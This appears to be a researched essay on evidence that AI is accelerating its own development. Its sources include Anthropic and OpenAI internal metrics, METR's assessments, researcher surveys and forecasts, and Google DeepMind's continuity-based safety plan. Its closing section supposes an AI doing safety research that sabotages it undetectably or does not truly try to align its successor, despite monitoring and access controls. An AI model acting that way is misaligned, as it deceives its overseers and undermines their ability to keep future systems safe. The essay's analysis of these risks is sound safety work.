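The equations cannot show whether AI is already speeding up its own development. AI companies have most of the data that could show this, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published some of it. Their figures cover the share of code that AI writes, the share of research tasks it completes, staff productivity, and the pace at which models improve. An intelligence explosion depends on the pace of model improvement, which can increase only slightly even when the other three measures rise steeply.

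### From code to progress

Suppose AI writes 90% of a company's code, but coding still takes a fifth as long as it used to because people have to explain what they want and check the result. If coding once filled half of a researcher's 40-hour week, the same work now takes 24 hours, 4 for coding and 20 for everything else. The researcher is 1.67 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would be only twice as fast. The steps that have not sped up limit the whole process, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

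When AI makes researchers faster, research speeds up by less, because experiments also need chips. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt assumes that the speed of research on algorithms is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is how fast the staff work and C is the computing power for experiments. In an example where AI has taken over nine tenths of the coding and staff work 1.67 times as fast, this research goes 1.32 times as fast if C is fixed. Greenblatt also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 1.32 + 1/3, or about 1.2 times as fast as before.

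Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

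If code and other work matter equally, so that a researcher's output is proportional to the square root of each, then eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives 2.8 times the output. But AI may use more lines of code than people do for the same job. If it uses 1.8 times as many, output is only 2.1 times as high. If half the code also has no research value, output is 1.5 times as high. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which of these figures is closest.

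Under this formula, extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. For example, a researcher might test ten ideas instead of working out in advance which one is best. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, the gain would be much smaller. Researchers who no longer did any coding would have time to do twice as much other work, so they could use at most twice as much code, and most of an eightfold increase would be wasted.

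One of Anthropic's examples shows how hard it is to value the extra code. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic had not assigned anyone to do it, so the work was presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. This is why METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey of people who use AI at work. Greenblatt made a similar point on the Redwood Research blog, guessing that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90% of their code, because much of the code that AI makes easy to write has little value.

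Anthropic has also found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. When Anthropic ran it on old code, the reviewer found about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai. This kind of bottleneck can therefore ease as AI improves, though people still have to decide how much to trust the reviewer.

### The share of research tasks

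Code is only one part of research, so in September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The measure is meant to show how far AI is building the next version of itself. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic arrived at this figure. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person only supervises. None of the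 work was fully autonomous, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

The rating scale may exaggerate how sudden the rise from under 1% to 26% was, much as all-or-nothing scoring does on tests. A task counts as led by AI only once people's help is light enough to count as supervision, and many tasks may have reached that point in the same few months. Claude's ratings of its own work could also be too generous or too harsh. Because the tasks come from July, some may be work people took on only because Claude could do it.

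OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at tasks that researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results by how long a person would need:

| Length of task for a person | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

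These percentages are not comparable with Anthropic's 26%, which covers work whether or not anyone gave it to an AI. OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, so the table understates progress if they give agents harder work as the agents improve, and overstates it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at. Agents also did much better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

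The amount of work agents do has grown faster than their success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research division used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but researchers had more computing power too. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these figures.

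AI does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks the model to make it faster. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these gains do not carry over to real training runs, because they depend on how inefficient the original program is.

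Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how each session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. For Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the figure was 51%. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, models gave the better suggestion only about 20% of the time. Claude could therefore catch many mistakes, but letting it make every decision would probably have worsened the ones researchers had got right.

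### What staff say about their own productivity

In March 2026, Anthropic informally polled its research staff on how much they got done with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have done without AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer among the 130 who chose to take part was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

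Anthropic then estimated that overall progress had sped up by a factor of less than two, since research also needs computing power. It said that doubling the pace of progress through staff productivity would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. Anthropic's safety framework treats such a doubling as a "dramatic acceleration".

Greenblatt disagreed with both numbers. He objected that "four times as productive" is ambiguous. It could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. It could also mean that Anthropic would do equally well if it lost all its AI tools but everyone worked four times as fast, including in meetings. The second meaning is much more demanding, because people would choose different work without AI. Greenblatt guessed that the figure in the second sense was about 1.55. If it were four, he would expect AI to automate coding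 in about 1.3 years instead of four years.

By October the answers were much higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that staff who voted by emoji in informal polls thought, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. The next table converts these estimates into overall progress, with computing power for experiments held fixed. It uses Greenblatt's weight for labour, 0.55, and the weight of one third from Ho and Whitfill's work on compute bottlenecks. Both columns assume that a third of progress comes from larger training runs.

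| Speed of staff | Overall progress, labour weight 1/3 | Overall progress, labour weight 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Greenblatt's guess, spring) | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times (March poll) | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 times (October polls) | 1.9 times | 2.9 times |
| 40 times (Anthropic's condition for doubling) | 2.6 times | 5.4 times |

Progress doubles when staff are about 5.3 times as fast with Greenblatt's weight, or about 16 times as fast with the lower weight. Both figures are far below 40, so Anthropic was either giving labour very little weight or assuming that its poll greatly overstated productivity. Greenblatt allowed for the second possibility but asked the company to publish its reasoning.

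There is good reason to distrust what people say about their own speed. METR (2026) describes a trial in early 2025 in which developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but its later trial was only weak evidence of how much. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

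### METR's review of the February risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the wording could have affected the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A more basic problem was that the argument focused on full automation, although AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence.

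METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 suggested that the model could not automate research in important fields, and nobody had reported that it had done so. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right in February, but its survey would have been a poor way to detect when that conclusion stopped being true.

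### METR's assessment of Anthropic in October

METR then tried to measure progress itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of what those models could do.

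Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score on which Mythos Preview had stood out in April. METR found that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before.

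The 95% confidence interval for that figure is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

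METR also looked for the cause of the acceleration and ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Another researcher said AI might speed up progress by letting people try many more ideas, since they used to skip some experiments that each took a day or two to program. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and METR had no decisive evidence, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes.

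If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. That requires staff to work about 4.2 times as fast with Greenblatt's weight for labour, or nearly 11 times as fast with the weight of one third. The second figure is close to what staff reported in the October polls, so the polls and METR's estimate can both be right if computing power severely limits research. If it limits research less, staff were probably overestimating their speed by a factor of about three.

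Readers cannot check most of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

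Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis is the most important part of the forecast because, in the models of self-improvement described earlier, the strength of the bottlenecks largely determines whether the loop speeds up or fades.

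An earlier public statement by Anthropic was also more definite than its private one. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two times and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from one of the private measures that progress was 1.97 times as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

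The assessment is still the best evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR had better access than any earlier outside evaluator is known to have had, and its conclusion surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But the estimate covers tasks with clear goals and gradable results, which companies can train their models on directly. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI is improving equally fast at choosing research questions, which a fully automated loop would also need.

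### A jump or a lasting change of pace

If progress over one year is about twice as fast as before, the cause could be a single jump, a lasting change of pace, or progress that keeps getting faster. Suppose an index that used to rise 14 points a year rose 27 points in one year. The table shows how each possibility could produce that rise and what would follow.

| | Gain after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
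|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 13 points in the third month, otherwise the old pace | 20 | 27 | 41 |
| The pace rises once, to 27 points a year | 13.5 | 27 | 54 |
| The pace rises steadily, from 14 to 40 points a year within the first year | 10 | 27 | 80 |

All three give the same total after one year. Scores from during the year should help to distinguish them, but a single model's score can easily be wrong by three points, which is about how much a new constant pace and a steadily rising one would differ after six months. The difference would be obvious after two years.

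Mowshowitz writes that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped with Mythos Preview and otherwise continued at the old rate. Anthropic's unreleased models make that less likely, because they suggest that the gains continued after Mythos Preview. When METR included these models, dating each by when most employees could use it, the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9. However, Anthropic had made relatively slow progress before late 2025, and some of the later gain may have been a recovery from that.

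Progress shows no sign of a jump relative to inputs. At OpenAI, agents and people together put in 4.1 workdays for every day that people worked. If Anthropic's research effort grew by a similar factor while progress doubled, each unit of effort produced only about half as much as before. This comparison is very rough, because an agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's. But AI labour is a new and fast-growing input, and progress that speeds up because of it would be expected both in the early stages of a fast but continuous takeoff and in a feedback loop that later fades because of strong bottlenecks.

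AI is therefore probably making the development of better AI noticeably faster at Anthropic. The data do not show that this loop can keep accelerating without more chips and staff, and Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that it could not yet do so. To settle the question, Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and how quickly their algorithms become more efficient.

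Test scores alone may soon be less useful. Two weeks after the assessment of Anthropic, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

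## What AI researchers and forecasters believe

AI researchers had been giving their views on an intelligence explosion for a decade before 2026, when AI companies began to publish detailed figures on how much their own work was speeding up. The longest record comes from three surveys that Katja Grace of AI Impacts ran with colleagues in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The typical respondent thought an explosion was quite possible but did not expect one soon after human-level AI.

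### Three surveys of AI researchers

The surveys went to people who had recently published at leading machine-learning conferences, and each included three questions about an explosion.

The first question was about the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. According to the argument, this loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents chose one of five ranges for how likely the argument was to be broadly correct.

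For the other two questions, respondents were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were asked for the chance that technological progress worldwide would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, and for the chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions. Both questions covered two dates, two years and thirty years after such machines exist.

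Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare the median answers from all three years:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who replied (response rate) | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Argument for an explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Dramatic speed-up within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatic speed-up within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
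| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Each question went to a random subset of respondents, so these medians come from between 213 and 386 answers.

The first question asks about an argument for what the loop *could* do, so a researcher who gives an explosion only a one-in-five chance might still call the argument broadly correct. The second question is closer to a forecast. The third counts machines that are either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper than humans, so an AI no more capable than a person would qualify if it cost a thousandth as much. Even so, the median estimate of the chance within two years was only 10%.

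Respondents also disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 50% for the probability of a dramatic speed-up within two years, and from 1% to 25% for vastly superior machines. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the share who thought the argument "quite unlikely" to be correct fell from 25% to 20% between 2016 and 2022, and the share who thought it "quite likely" fell from 12% to 7%. If we take the midpoint of each answer's range, the average rose only from 43% to 45%.

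Views about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive changed much more. The year by which respondents collectively gave it a 50% chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. Researchers' views about what would happen after such machines arrived seem not to have changed, though the medians could have missed a small change because people tend to answer in round numbers.

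None of the three questions mentions inputs, so someone who expects a fast but continuous takeoff could give the same answers as someone who expects a jump relative to inputs. The surveys therefore show what researchers thought about the speed of progress over time, but not whether they expected a discontinuity.

There are also good reasons not to rely heavily on these numbers. In 2023, respondents asked for the year when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities at fixed dates put it 34 years away. The 2016 respondents collectively expected machines to beat humans at every task within 45 years, but expected the job of AI researcher to take 80 to 124 years to automate, depending on where they had studied. These forecasts contradict each other, since AI research is one of the tasks. Researchers may have been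 too inclined to think their own work was special, which matters here because an intelligence explosion would start with the automation of AI research.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked whether researchers talk about an intelligence explosion at work, which surveys of this kind do not show. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025.

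They found seven of the 25 participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and eight through conference workshops on related topics. They found the other ten through professional contacts and by asking earlier participants to suggest people with different views. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, including three professors and five PhD students. The remaining five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

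Severin Field read the transcripts and grouped the recurring ideas. For the paper's charts, Anthropic's Claude read the anonymised transcripts one at a time and classified each person's position, and it could answer "unsure".

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that this automation would make every other risk from AI worse. In 17 interviews, participants worried that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

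But many who took the idea seriously doubted that it would lead to explosive growth. In sixteen interviews, people raised technical objections like those sceptics have published. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. One company researcher criticised the "all or nothing" view of self-improvement, arguing that self-improvement was already happening and would continue gradually.

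Participants also disagreed about how AI would come to automate research. Those at companies mostly thought incremental improvements would be enough, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. So the company participants, who talked most about an explosion, mostly did not think it required a jump relative to inputs. If the academics are right, automation may come later but would be harder to predict.

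These counts are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random, and they found some of them because they had written about self-improving AI. People who think the subject is silly were probably also less likely to spend an hour discussing it. No second person checked Field's coding of the answers, and some of the numbers are hard to reconcile. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most advanced systems for internal use. In the results, only half of the 20 people with a clear answer expected companies to keep such models internal, and six others thought it would depend on circumstances.

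### Companies and universities

In the clearest finding, all seven current company researchers said people at work regularly discussed recursive self-improvement and their employers encouraged this. One said the company's leaders raised the risks themselves. Another said even colleagues who did not believe in AGI had these discussions.

Seven people are a small sample. If only 65% of company researchers would answer this way, seven picked at random would all do so about one time in twenty, and Field and colleagues did not pick theirs at random. But each participant was also describing a workplace, and a few reliable witnesses are enough to establish that a company discusses something. It is fairly safe to conclude that leading AI companies knew about the possibility of an explosion by 2025 and talked about it openly.

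Academics described a different atmosphere. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem. Another said anyone who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said academics look as if they don't know enough when they don't criticise an idea.

Field and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference between company staff and academics. Company staff had seen AI overcome one supposed limit after another, while academics remembered decades of broken promises. Bold predictions help companies impress investors, but academics have to satisfy reviewers, who reward doubt. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to take a job at an AI company. If this last effect is strong, company staff would be more convinced than academics even if they learned nothing from working there.

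Academics may also be more open to the idea than they sound, because they are reluctant to bring up a disreputable subject with colleagues. In the confidential 2016 survey, 82% of respondents worked in academia, and 51% gave the argument for an intelligence explosion at least a roughly even chance of being correct.

The subject has become more respectable since the interviews. The 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues treats an explosion as a serious possibility, and its authors include academics such as Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A major machine-learning conference also scheduled a workshop on recursive self-improvement for 2026. But people who sign warnings are not typical of their departments.

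There is much less evidence about other countries. A professor at a Chinese university told Field and colleagues that users of the social network Weibo thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies were more interested in making money from applications. Several participants described similar scepticism in Europe, particularly in Germany and Britain. Field and colleagues call these comparisons speculative, and none of the seven participants who were company researchers at the time worked for a Chinese developer.

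Surveys do not support the idea that Asian researchers are generally more sceptical about AI. In 2016, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had taken theirs in North America expected it in 74. In 2023, the Asian group's date was still 11 years earlier than everyone else's. However, many of these researchers had since moved abroad, and a person can expect human-level AI soon without expecting an intelligence explosion.

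### Why discussion is not evidence of action

A company can regularly discuss an intelligence explosion without changing what it does. Most research scientists do not decide when to train or release a model. Field and colleagues planned to ask whether the discussions were thought experiments or serious planning, but their paper describes no company decision that resulted from them.

One company researcher mentioned a personal plan based on the assumption that the length of task AI could complete would double every four months. The researcher thought five more doublings might bring it to 40 hours, which would take 20 months, until about spring 2027. The plan did not allow for a sudden jump.

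Someone who believes that automated research is close and could cause an explosion might slow down to make it safer, or might use every available chip to get there first. Many participants expected companies to follow their commercial interests. In 12 interviews, people said companies would keep AI capable of research to themselves to protect their lead. In 10, they said companies might get more value from using scarce chips for their own research than from serving customers.

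People who agreed about the danger still disagreed about what to do. Participants were divided over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. A forecasting researcher argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger that motivated it. A company researcher thought AI might cross a red line without much happening, in which case a ban would have blocked useful progress for nothing. Almost all participants supported more transparency, which is easier for a company than stopping development.

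Better evidence of action would be a sacrifice a company would not otherwise have made, such as postponing a profitable model or moving researchers from capabilities to safety.

### What forecasters changed their minds about in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of scientists, economists, industry leaders and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, in spring 2026 the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

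The panel had been underestimating short-term progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the institute's late 2025 survey on AI improving AI. The median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

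In the spring round, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the best model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

A less cautious group made more accurate predictions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents to its open survey were about right on AI test scores for 2025. Their median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Their accuracy on test scores is a reason to give that date some weight, but anyone could take part, and predicting next year's test scores is much easier than predicting when AI will surpass people at every cognitive task.

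The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has changed its dates several times. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent within a single year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later. The group's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had brought his median for that milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, the group's forecasts became only slightly shorter (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

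The year's largest change in forecasts came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November the group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

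Their main evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic. From it, they estimated that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (The figure of 1.8 in the previous section comes from adding up the causes of the acceleration. Multiplying them gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was below 4% in the most aggressive version of their model.

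The group checked the new date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |

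These results support each other less than they seem to, because several rely on the same evidence from Anthropic. The last also relies on staff reports of their own speed, and such reports have been unreliable before.

The update moves the expected arrival of automated research earlier and raises the estimate of how much AI was already accelerating progress. It also implies a fast takeoff in calendar time. Suppose someone gives a 75% chance to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance to AI that beats experts at nearly everything by the same date. If the second can come only after the first, their chance of the second arriving by then, given that the first does, is two in three.

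But most of the forecast's methods extend recent trends, and it does not rely on a jump relative to inputs. The speed-up that surprised the group came from AI doing more of the research, which made one of the inputs grow faster than their model predicted. This is case A again, sooner than they had expected.

The forecast is also only as reliable as METR's estimate. METR put Anthropic's overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3, which the same multiplication converts to an AI speed-up between 1.2 and 2.4. At 1.2, the group would have had much less reason to change its dates.

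## Safety plans that assume no sudden jump

AI companies also have to make forecasts when they write safety plans for AI they have not built yet, because they must decide what kind of surprise to prepare for. Google DeepMind has explained its choice in the most detail.

### Google DeepMind's "approximate continuity"

In the plan that Google DeepMind published in April 2025, Shah and colleagues list "approximate continuity" as one of their five main assumptions. It means that general capability rises smoothly with inputs, though not necessarily over time. They admit that if developers went in a single step from the chatbots of 2025 to AI that could replace all human economic activity, Google DeepMind would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

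The plan allows for smaller surprises, as long as they meet three conditions:

- They are not too large. A model should not go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step. The harms that most concern Shah and colleagues require complex plans, which an unreliable model would fail to complete.
- They are not too frequent. A company can afford an emergency effort now and then, but not all the time.
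- They are not too general. A jump in one narrow ability is less dangerous if the model still lacks other abilities that a real task requires.

Shah and colleagues support the assumption with four claims. The first, based on the AI Impacts study, is that large jumps have been rare in technologies that many people were working to improve. The second is that average scores across many tasks rise smoothly as models grow. One team predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power used for the model itself.

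The third claim is that sudden gains on single tasks do happen but rarely take a model from guessing to above 90%. Shah and colleagues found only a few such cases. They describe two, GPT-3 on arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a test chosen to trip up language models. In both cases, training compute had risen by a factor of about ten or more. The fourth claim is that no proposed cause of a future jump is convincing. Of the proposed causes, they take thresholds most seriously. For example, asking a model to reason step by step helps only if the model is large enough, but average scores with this technique still improve smoothly with size.

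They acknowledge that researchers often find a smooth measure of an ability only after the ability has appeared, which is too late for a forecast. They also note that many studies change only the size of the model, and so miss jumps that might come from better tools or better ways of using the model.

A year later, Claude Mythos Preview's sudden skill at exploiting software bugs broke the first condition. The plan gives cyberattacks as an example of a danger that developers can prepare for. The third condition held, since Mythos Preview's general capability stayed close to the trend. But that is less reassuring for misuse than for an AI acting alone, because a human attacker can supply the abilities the model lacks.

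### What the assumption allows

If capability rises smoothly, each model is a fair test of the methods developers will use on the next one. A company can find its mistakes as it goes and needs to prepare only for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next few increases in scale. The plan therefore covers AI only up to the level of the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues think such AI could exist by 2030.

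They leave several other problems for later, including superintelligence, AI that edits its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and AI whose goals change as it learns during use. They reason that safeguards are much easier to design once it is clear how an ability will arise, and that smooth progress should give enough warning.

To extrapolate the right trends, the company still has to know what its current models can do. Releasing them helps, because users find abilities that the developer missed. But a release can also cause a jump, a risk that Shah and colleagues mention. If someone outside the company discovers a trick that makes existing models much more capable, every user suddenly has access to abilities that nobody has tested for safety.

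They also say that if current methods stop producing progress, much of the plan would lose its relevance, but much of the danger would disappear too. If a new paradigm replaces current methods, many of the plans "will no longer be appropriate" and the company would have to reconsider its whole approach. They think a new paradigm is unlikely in the near future, partly because they see no mature alternative that is improving as fast. The lack of a visible alternative is only weak evidence against the kind of system Steven Byrnes predicts, because that system would give little warning.

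It is also unclear what would count as a new paradigm. In Filan's interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Albanie, a co-author of the plan, says that replacing the Transformer would not count, and that even evolutionary search, which improves systems by trial and selection, would in some sense fit the current paradigm. His example of a new paradigm is a human brain copied into a computer. By that standard, Byrnes's brain-like algorithm might not trigger a rethink, although it could cause the jump that the plan rules out. A large departure from the trend relative to inputs, whatever its cause, would be a better trigger for a rethink.

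### Keeping up with acceleration

Shah and colleagues see a significant chance that automated AI research would cause a large jump in capabilities in a short time, so the plan has to work even if progress becomes extremely fast.

Suppose a company always has safeguards ready for the next doubling of research effort, and needs three months to build and test each new set. If effort doubles once a year, the company has nine months to spare. If automation makes effort double every month, effort grows eightfold while the company builds one set. It must then either build safeguards three times as fast or slow its research.

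Shah and colleagues also want to use AI to speed up safety research. They expect safety and capabilities research to accelerate at roughly similar rates at first, because both involve tasks such as programming experiments and creating datasets. If so, safety work could stay on schedule relative to total research effort, even as each step took less calendar time.

Filan asked Albanie what would happen if new safeguards were needed every three days, and then every day and a half. Albanie agreed that AI would have to do much of the work in that case. If the company could not be confident enough that it was safe to continue, progress would have to stop. So the plan relies on the company's willingness to stop, as well as on continuity.

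One reason to doubt that safety research would keep up is that the AI doing the research might not be trustworthy. The plan includes monitoring and access controls to prevent a badly behaved AI from causing severe harm, but Shah and colleagues point out that these measures would not make the AI try its best to align its successor. The AI could also sabotage the research in ways that are hard to detect.

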